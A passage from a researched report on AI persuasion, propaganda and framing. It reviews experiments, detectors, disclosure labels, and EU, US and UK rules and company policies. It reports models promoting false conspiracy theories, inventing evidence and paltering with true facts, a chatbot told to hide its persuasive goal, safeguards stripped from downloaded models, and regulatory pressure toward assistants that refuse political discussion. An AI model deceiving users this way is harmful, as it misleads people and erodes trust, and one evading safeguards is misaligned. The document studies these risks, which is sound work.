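The two lowest rates are about as low as this classifier can measure, since it also flagged 14.4 percent of the articles that Llama wrote when the researchers asked for something other than propaganda. The same classifier helped sort the training articles, so the model could in principle have learned to avoid being flagged while still writing what a human reader would call propaganda. That is unlikely, because two people also checked 50 ORPO articles. One judged 49 to be free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 to be.

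Jose and colleagues did not test whether the model could still write a good charity appeal or flood warning, which may need fear and strong words. A model that answered every request for persuasion with a dry report would get a perfect score. The techniques they counted also mostly concern wording and appeal, so a model could avoid all of them and still choose the starting year that makes the data in a table look most frightening.

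### Telling a model to use only true claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a limit on a model's factual claims instead of its style. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

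| Model | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

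When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, its arguments for a theory changed people's belief about as much as its arguments against one. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved 7 percent that far.

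The instruction to use accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and barely weakened the debunking. It worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, GPT-4o did not promote the theory as told, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85 percent it did promote the theory, but with only 64 percent of its usual effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

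0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

close to the 4.6 that the researchers observed. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply. But on these figures weaker arguments explain somewhat more than half of it, because they alone would have reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.6. The split is rough, since GPT-4o may have complied more readily when a theory had more true facts on its side.

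The remaining 4.6-point increase matters most for framing because it shows that a model instructed to be accurate still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The persuasion did not depend on a few lies among the facts. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average.

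A truth constraint is likely to do even less in ordinary politics. Somebody who promotes a false theory soon runs short of true material, but both sides of an argument about housing or policing have plenty. All the burglary messages, including the alarming one, would satisfy an instruction to be accurate. A rule that caught them would have to require any fact that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, such as the 80 burglaries five years ago, and somebody would have to decide which facts those are. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for truthfulness standards, warns that every mechanism for judging truth makes errors and that governments could capture one for propaganda or censorship. It therefore favours rules against egregious untruths only. People disagree more about which facts are relevant than about which are true, so the warning applies even more strongly to a rule about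 which facts to include.

An instruction also protects nobody if the person writing it wants to mislead. The fourth experiment tested the safeguards that developers had built into newer models. Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed four of these models to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theories in 88 to 97 percent of conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 percent. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false. Developers have since replaced all four models, but GPT-5.2's results show that a developer can make a capable model stay truthful even when a user instructs it otherwise.

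Corrections also worked. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These conditions were ideal because the correction was immediate and came with an admission of deceit. The correction also relied on rebutting false claims, which a paltering message may not contain.

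People were more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The posts were only drafts, but the result suggests that some new false beliefs would not spread far.

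### Adding context to a chart

Software that displays data can supply missing comparisons without judging the argument. Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, tested this on charts of COVID-19 cases by country and of share prices. Each chart had a caption that oversold a mediocre performer. For example, a financial adviser recommended a share as "one of the best investments" when it had done worse than about two-thirds of the others.

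Every one of the 487 participants saw one chart with a single line and two with five extra grey lines for comparison. The researchers chose the extra lines in five ways:

- markers at fixed percentiles of all the data, such as the middle value and the top 5 percent
- real countries or companies that tracked those percentiles closely
- a typical member of each of five clusters of similar curves
- similar countries or companies, which ChatGPT-5 picked
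- five countries or companies at random

Participants estimated where the country or company ranked among all the others, from 0 to 100. Extra lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and about 3.3 points for shares. They also made people feel better informed, by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

The lines also raised trust in the chart by half a point, although the caption was just as misleading as before. Nadib and colleagues count this as a benefit. A chart with more context deserves more trust, but readers may extend some of that trust to the caption. Random lines raised trust as much as carefully chosen ones, so people seem to have responded more to the presence of context than to its quality.

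Similar countries and companies were the riskiest choice of comparison. For Belarus, the extra lines showed Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Serbia. If a whole region is doing badly, a mediocre country looks good beside its neighbours. In the COVID-19 charts, people who saw similar countries judged the rank less accurately than people who saw no extra lines. The choice of comparison also frames the data, and even a well-meant comparison can mislead. The percentile and cluster methods, which show the spread of the whole dataset, improved accuracy most.

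In the burglary example, such lines would show how the town compares with other towns. They would not show the 80 burglaries five years ago, because every line covers the same years as the original chart. The experiment shows that the lines helped people read charts. Their effect on persuasion is unknown, because Nadib and colleagues did not ask whether people would follow the advice in the caption.

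### Labels that name the author

The simplest addition to a text is a label saying that a machine wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

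The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. This effect differed by 0.1 points between messages with an AI label and those with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The AI label failed to weaken the messages even though almost 95 percent of the people who saw it believed it. It also did not change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them. Older people may be an exception, since they moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one. The AI label described the AI as an expert, and a blunter label might have made the messages less persuasive.

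Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in conversation. They tested a prominent AI label of the kind EU rules now encourage. 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, on issues where earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Opinion shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The label probably made little difference because at least 98 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

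*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that readers in an experiment found articles with an AI label less trustworthy, although they rated them as accurate and fair. A publisher who labels honest machine-written news may therefore lose trust, while labels do little to reduce the influence of a propaganda campaign.

Labels can also change how people judge the content around them. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Labelling machine-written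 text could therefore make unlabelled propaganda written by people more believable. The Debrief reports another experiment, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

### Warnings about persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both a label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal. The shift in opinion fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so the smaller shift did not come from people giving up early.

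The disclosure revealed several things at once, and the chatbot's order to hide its goal may have been the most damaging. Many people would distrust a chatbot with secret orders whatever it was arguing for. An honest campaign might lose less influence by stating its purpose, but this experiment can't show how much less. The disclosure also made people judge the campaign's methods more harshly and support stronger penalties against it, which gives dishonest campaigns another reason not to disclose.

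A general warning about AI persuasion does not depend on the chatbot's operator being honest. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable additional effect.

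The warning reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was small partly because some of the tests produced little persuasion to prevent. The first experiment was about housing policy and randomly assigned the chatbot to use facts or emotional appeals. The second covered 15 issues, including immigration, the death penalty and gun sales. The warning's effect varied no more between these tests than chance would explain, so there is no sign that it fails against emotional appeals. However, the separate estimates for each test are imprecise.

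The warning fits the problem of framing better than a truth constraint does, because it alerts people to selective emphasis as well as mistakes. A reader who remembers it might ask what the burglary figures were in earlier years. Unlike a label, the warning may also give people new information, since they already know that a chatbot is a machine but many may think it is neutral.

It is uncertain whether the warning makes people more discerning or only more stubborn. Their general trust in AI did not measurably fall, which is mildly reassuring. But in both experiments the chatbot was always trying to persuade, so resistance always counted as success. Neither pair of researchers tested the same warning before an honest correction of a false belief. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether toward a conspiracy theory or away from it. A warning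 that lowers trust in a particular conversation might therefore weaken good arguments along with bad ones.

No one in these experiments saw the warning a hundred times, either. People learn to ignore notices that appear on every screen, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of their disclosure may weaken with repetition.

### Detecting persuasion techniques in text

A platform could scan for suspicious texts instead of warning about every conversation. To build a detector, researchers ask people to mark passages in news articles and name the persuasion technique in each. A program learns from these examples which words and contexts go with which technique. It then estimates the probability of each technique in a new text and reports those above a threshold. A large language model can also detect the techniques without special training if the prompt lists them.

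Liu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *PropaInsight*, tried to go beyond techniques. They wanted a system to mark the passage, describe the feelings it would arouse and the facts it would draw attention to or away from, and infer the author's aim. They scored the first task by how well the program's passages overlapped with the annotators':

*overlap score* = *text marked by both* / *text marked by either*

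If an annotator and a program each mark ten words and have five in common, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored between 0.07 and 0.15 when given no examples. A small Llama model trained on similar articles scored 0.51 on articles about the war in Ukraine and 0.41 on articles about politics.

That improvement is weaker evidence about real propaganda than it seems, because GPT-4 wrote those articles using techniques that the researchers chose at random. On real news articles, the trained Llama scored 0.18, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4-Turbo after seeing one example. More training data might have helped, since Liu and colleagues had only 79 real articles, but techniques that a machine inserts on request may also be easier to find. With or without training, the models described authors' aims in words close to the annotator's. But only one person annotated each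 article, so nobody knows how often two people would infer the same aim.

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked models which of 14 propaganda techniques appeared anywhere in a news article. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, achieved an F1 score of 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall, and researchers used the same measure to score human readers of fallacies. Gemini found 78 percent of the techniques that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had not marked 46 percent of the techniques it reported. Creanga and colleagues call the result a new record, but it isn't comparable with the earlier record of 0.62, which came from a task where programs received the exact passage and had to name its technique.

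Scores for individual techniques varied widely around the average. The same model scored 0.94 on loaded language, 0.82 on name-calling, 0.64 on appeals to fear and only 0.18 on the bandwagon technique, which urges people to join in because others have. Even the 0.94 may overstate the model's ability. Loaded language was the most common technique in the collection, and if it appears in 90 percent of articles, a program that labels every article as containing it will score 0.95.

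Scores have been lower in tests that covered other languages. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 for loaded language and from 0 to 0.15 for appeals to fear or prejudice. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights suspect sentences for readers. Its F1 averages 0.24 across 23 techniques and nine languages, with each technique weighted equally.

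### Why detectors flag honest speech

Many errors come from treating emotion as a sign of manipulation. Jose and colleagues' classifier for flag-waving flagged a message whose writer was thankful to be safe after an earthquake and was praying for "our state". The fear classifier had trouble distinguishing alarmist predictions from sober reports that people were worried about the next earthquake. The loaded-language classifier flagged text that described sugar prices as "languishing". These programs respond to words and can't assess whether the fear fits the danger, which is the difference between a flood warning and scaremongering.

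Classifiers also make mistakes with quotations. A reporter who writes that fans called a goalkeeper "useless" is describing name-calling, but the classifier may count it as the reporter's own. Exaggeration is hard to judge from the sentence alone, because an event described as "catastrophic" may really have been that bad. People struggle with these cases too. When annotators first labelled one of the main training collections, they agreed only weakly on which phrases were propaganda and which technique each one used, so a program trained on their labels learns from inconsistent examples.

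When propaganda is rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose that one article in a hundred is propaganda, and that a detector catches 98 percent of it while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everything else. In a million articles, it would flag 9,800 pieces of propaganda and 19,800 honest articles, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The 2 percent rate is optimistic, since Jose and colleagues' classifier flagged 14.4 percent of Llama's ordinary articles. Such a detector could help a researcher choose what to read or prompt a reader to look twice at a sentence, but a platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove more honest articles than propaganda.

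Detectors of this kind would also miss most framing by selection. The reassuring burglary message contains no insults, threats or flags, and its only loaded words are "just" and "none at all". A program would need the original table to find what is wrong with it. Where the data are public, comparing a message with its source is more promising than searching its wording, but none of these detectors makes that comparison.

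### Models that anyone can download

A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, add instructions that users can't see, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls don't apply to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model on a private machine and train it further.

The experiments on safeguards depended on the freedom to download and modify models. Jose and colleagues downloaded Llama 3.1 and trained it against propaganda on a single high-end graphics processor. Further training can also remove safeguards, and it costs little compared with building a model. Other developers had already removed them this way from some of the Llama models that Insikt Group suspected were behind the Storm-1516 websites. Hosting a model instead of releasing it does not fully protect its safeguards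 either, since Costello and colleagues obtained a version of GPT-4o without them through post-training.

Small open models can write messages that use propaganda techniques, whether or not those messages influence readers. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 write attacks on 972 press releases, mostly from American defence and research agencies. The models produced 134,136 messages, using all 23 propaganda techniques in a standard catalogue. The researchers generated some of these messages on their own machines.

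Careful training before release still has some value, because many users will never alter the model. But a determined operator can start from any capable model that is already public, including one whose developer took no precautions, and nobody can recall the copies. Only safeguards on the reader's side remain against such an operator. A detector, to the extent that it works, can be used on text from any source. A school, broadcaster or platform can give a general warning without the cooperation of whoever runs the model, though Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only on people who were about to start a conversation.

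## Laws and company rules on manipulative AI

Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, but the law still applies to what they do with it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on manipulative AI. It bans some manipulative uses, requires disclosure for others, and will require risk checks for systems meant to sway elections. Emotional or one-sided framing breaks these rules only if there is another problem, such as the harm the message causes, the way it reaches people, or a missing label.

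### The EU ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. On 4 February, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain how it interprets the ban. The Commission describes them as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

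A regulator has to show a forbidden technique, a distortion of behaviour, significant harm, and a plausible causal link between them.

Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The word "misleading" matters for framing because true statements can mislead. The Commission also lists "misdirection" as a subliminal technique, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. The alarming burglary message does something similar when it points to one year's rise and leaves out the 80 burglaries five years ago. But it only loosely fits the definition, because the message omits the earlier figure instead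 of distracting readers from it.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The Commission notes that a model can learn manipulative habits from its training text, or because they earned it higher scores in training. But it also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer took suitable precautions. It is unclear whether a slant that a model learned by accident would count as a manipulative habit or as incidental manipulation.

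The technique must also distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission requires a substantial impact, not just a minor influence. It borrows from consumer law and cites a ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision, so accuracy is not a complete defence. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but they can consider a particular person when the system tailors its messages.

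Significant harm means serious damage to a person's body, mind or finances. Authorities weigh how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission accepts that wider harm to society can compound harm to individuals, but it does not list a changed opinion or vote as a harm in itself.

It also describes lawful persuasion. A persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but should be open about the system's aims, supply relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to judge for themselves. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban does not cover transparent and accurate emotional appeals. It describes the threshold for the ban as high and partly subjective.

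### Three cases

If an assistant slants a summary without being asked to, its developer can't escape the ban just by showing that the slant was an accident, though precautions against slant would help. The size of the effect is a bigger obstacle for a regulator. In the experiment on raw milk and similar topics, one-sided search summaries shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be hard to present as a substantial distortion of behaviour. A case about health could still meet every condition of the ban, for example if an assistant kept describing only the benefits of raw milk, and people drank it and fell seriously ill. The Commission treats health, education and elections as sensitive contexts, where it is less willing to excuse a model's accidental falsehoods.

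A party that commissions a frightening campaign clearly intends to influence people. It may use fear lawfully if it is open about its aims and gives voters relevant, accurate information. The alarming burglary message is accurate but leaves out relevant information, so a regulator might call it misleading. The regulator would then have to identify a significant harm, and a resident who buys a new lock or votes for a different council has not suffered one. A campaign that drove people to attack a minority would cause significant harm, and the Commission gives a chatbot that encourages such violence as an example. The AI Act would not apply if a human copywriter wrote the same messages without AI.

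The Commission describes manipulation as mostly hidden influence that leads people to decisions they might not make if they knew about it, and a covertly persuasive assistant comes closest to that description. An intention to distort behaviour can count even when the effect is uncertain. The ban would cover an assistant that secretly steered its users into ruinous loans, but probably not one that secretly argued about basic income, like the one in the eight-week experiment, because a changed view of basic income is not a physical, psychological or financial injury.

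Most political cases therefore depend on the harm condition. EU consumer law has no such threshold and also forbids misleading practices, but it covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so neither law covers covert political persuasion that doesn't meet the harm condition. FPF notes a similar gap for political profiling, which could affect citizens "significantly" under data protection law without causing "significant harm" under the AI Act. In *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act*, the European Partnership for Democracy complains that the guidelines lack concrete examples about elections.

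Fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their size as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover banned practices. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. There is little public evidence of how these authorities would prove that a system's words changed someone's decision. The guidelines rely mainly on hypothetical examples and analogies with consumer cases.

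The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but neither ban concerns persuasion.

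### Disclosing the machine but not the slant

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Organisations that use the systems must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

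Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), whether an AI-generated text needs a label depends on where it appears. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label if it appears on a newspaper's website. If a reader asks a chatbot to summarise the news and only that reader sees the result, the duty to label published text does not apply, because the summary has not been published. The reader must still know that the chatbot is an AI.

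Human review also removes the need for a label, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission (2026) requires reviewers to examine the content itself and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption lapses. A weather service's AI-written storm warning needs a label unless an official approves it first.

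Article 50 does not require a label on an AI-generated article if an editor properly reviews it and the publisher accepts responsibility under its own name. The Storm-1516 websites would fail these conditions, but enforcing the rule would require finding and fining their owners. The rule would be much less use against the former Sputnik Moldova editor who had Claude turn Moldovan news and polls into articles, because a publisher could meet the conditions and leave such articles unlabelled. The alarming burglary message could also pass the required fact-check. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, Article 50 requires transparency about AI and does not restrict what people may use it for.

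About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on these duties by 31 July 2026, according to Paul Weiss. Fines for breaching the duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The signatories intend to label their output, but in experiments labels have generally not made messages less persuasive.

### Elections and political advertising

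EU election rules pay more attention to who receives a message and how. The AI Act classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which means that a company can sell them only after a risk assessment. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems it covers and expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) analyses the draft:

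| Covered as high-risk | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Chatbots built to win support for a candidate or policy | Tools that generate campaign material |
| AI that targets and delivers political advertisements | General recommendation systems that also show political content |
| Applications that match voters with parties | General chatbots with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections |

The exclusion of tools that generate campaign material matters most for automatic framing. Software that writes 3,000 versions of the burglary story would stay outside the high-risk category, because voters see the finished leaflet but do not deal with the system that wrote it. The category would still include software that decides which resident receives which version.

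The draft has no clear rule on whether general chatbots count as voter advice tools. Its examples of safe behaviour are declining to give voting advice and giving only neutral, factual information about elections. According to EPD, a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool. A requirement to give neutral information would be the closest EU law comes to a rule about framing. Someone would then have to decide when a summary of a party's programme is neutral, and even the BBC's human writers framed about half of their political summaries.

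A separate EU regulation on political advertising, summarised in the Commission's guidelines on banned practices, has applied since October 2025. Advertisers may target people online only with data collected directly from them and with their explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions, or target anyone more than a year below voting age. They must also disclose how they target people and whether they use AI to do so. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed ordinary campaign ads from their services along with manipulative ones.

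The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, extends part of this protection beyond politics by banning platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the ban applies even where data protection law would otherwise allow the platform to process the data. A campaign could not target an advertisement at people whom a platform had profiled as anxious based on their medical history, but it could still show a frightening advertisement to everybody.

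The same law requires very large platforms and search engines, those that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties begin four months after designation, so ChatGPT's begin in December 2026. They may become the most useful EU rules on slanted assistants because they cover the effects of a whole service, so a regulator would not have to find one person whom a slanted answer had seriously harmed.

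The European Commission's guidance for platforms on election risks dates from 2024. On 10 November 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on a draft revision that deals with generative AI, as announced in *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. The consultation closed on 23 November. The result was still pending on 2 December, according to *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation.

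Enforcement has not kept pace with elections. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* recounts that the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks in December 2024. EU DisinfoLab reports that when Spain voted on 29 November 2026, fact-checkers were warning about false claims of fraud, but the Spanish authority responsible for the Digital Services Act lacked the powers to press platforms to act.

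### What American and British law can reach

In the United States, the First Amendment would make a European-style ban hard to apply to politics. A law that restricts political speech because of its content generally survives only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling public interest. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection simply because it is false. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material on free-speech grounds. If the Constitution protects many false statements about politics, it should protect an accurate crime statistic presented in frightening words even more strongly.

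American law can restrict manipulation more easily in commerce than in politics. The Constitution does not protect fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue businesses for deceptive practices, including misleading omissions. A company whose assistant secretly favoured an advertiser's products would therefore face more legal risk than one whose assistant secretly favoured a political party. The law is less settled on whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's own words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The question matters most when a chatbot's output has a slant that nobody requested and no human speaker chose the message.

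Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime. A person can commit it by misrepresenting something to affect British politics or public life, while acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one. Under the Act, even wholly or partly true information can be a misrepresentation if it is presented in a misleading way. This is an unusually direct legal description of deceptive framing. Parliament could write it so broadly because the offence requires a link to a foreign power. Without that requirement, as in a general law on political speech, the same wording would threaten domestic campaigners, newspapers and parties.

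### What AI companies test and forbid

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, the company decided to stop assessing models for persuasion before release, and instead to restrict campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its usage rules.

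Those rules can stop a campaign team from using ChatGPT, but they don't apply when a model slants its answers to ordinary users, because no customer has broken a rule.

OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its risk assessment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Signatories to the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess the same four risks. OpenAI signed that code, so regulation probably explains the change better than new evidence about persuasion does.

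Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. A summary that is slightly gloomier than its source would fall far below this threshold. Anthropic's equivalent framework, its scaling policy of October 2024, set no threshold for persuasion, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand the risk well enough.

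Anthropic's other rules apply more directly to everyday framing. Its usage policy, as revised in September 2025, allows ordinary political writing but forbids influence operations, deception that disrupts democratic processes, and targeting voters. In January 2026, it also published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading framing, even with true statements, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This standard would rule out both the alarming and the reassuring burglary messages as Claude's own summary of the figures.

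The honesty rules in Claude's constitution cover what Claude asserts on its own behalf, so they do not rule out a persuasive essay written at a user's request. Any other limits on such work have to come from the usage policy and Claude's judgement about harm.

| Rule | What it covers | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk framework | Harmful manipulation by a model | The model's risk tier | OpenAI, with input from outside experts |
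| OpenAI's usage policies | Campaigning, lobbying and election interference by customers | A violation that the company detects | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's risk framework | A model's power to change beliefs and behaviour | Test results close to the threshold | Google's own review bodies |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Influence operations, voter targeting and deception by customers | A violation that the company detects | Anthropic |
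| Claude's constitution | The model's own honesty, including selective emphasis | Anthropic trains the model to follow it | Anthropic |

In every row, the company that sells the model also does most of the checking. Outsiders can test a model's answers for slant, but they can't read customers' conversations or see how often a company overlooks a violation. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could check independently, but its procedures for imposing fines were still a draft in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft would let investigators restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

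OpenAI's position may also change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company is preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

### Tone, purpose and targeting

People who want stronger rules mostly do not ask governments to police emotional language. The Emotional AI Lab wants rules on how companies build, use and make money from systems that profile people's emotions. EPD wants the high-risk category to include software that analyses voters' data if its results feed directly into messages to voters.

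The free-expression objection is strongest against rules on tone. A parent campaigning for a safer road after a child's death has good reason to make people angry. A legal limit on emotion would require an official to decide how much fear or anger a subject deserves. Governments are often the target of that anger, so they have a motive to find it excessive. China already requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives the state authority over the opinions these services express. Automated enforcement would also flag some legitimate speech, because propaganda detectors raise false alarms.

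EU law does not regulate tone in this way, but vague rules can still discourage lawful speech. A company that faces a fine of 7 percent of its turnover may prefer an assistant that refuses to discuss politics. The draft election guidelines list a chatbot that declines to give voting advice as one example of a sufficient safeguard, which encourages such caution. Voters would then lose a tool that could show them what a campaign's figures leave out.

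Balance is no easier to regulate than tone. EU DisinfoLab reports that France's media regulator will apply television's pluralism rules to leading YouTube and social media creators during the 2027 presidential election. This puts a regulator in charge of how creators balance political views, although creators, unlike broadcasters, often attract an audience by taking sides. Supporters can argue that a creator with a television-sized audience should have a broadcaster's duties.

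Limits on targeting avoid both problems because they apply equally to cheerful and frightening messages from any party. They also protect privacy and make it more likely that opponents and journalists see the same messages as voters. But they may do little to reduce persuasion, since personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in experiments.

A rule requiring operators to disclose any instruction to promote a product, party or policy would better address covert assistants. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but an AI label alone did not. A regulator could check compliance by reading the instructions, without judging whether the assistant's arguments were true, fair or too emotional. If the rule applied only to companies that run assistants, it would not affect anonymous pamphleteers and dissidents.

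Some free-speech advocates would still object to compelled disclosure, and American courts might agree on political matters. The rule would also miss unintended slants and those a company introduced through training, which leaves no written instruction for a regulator to find.
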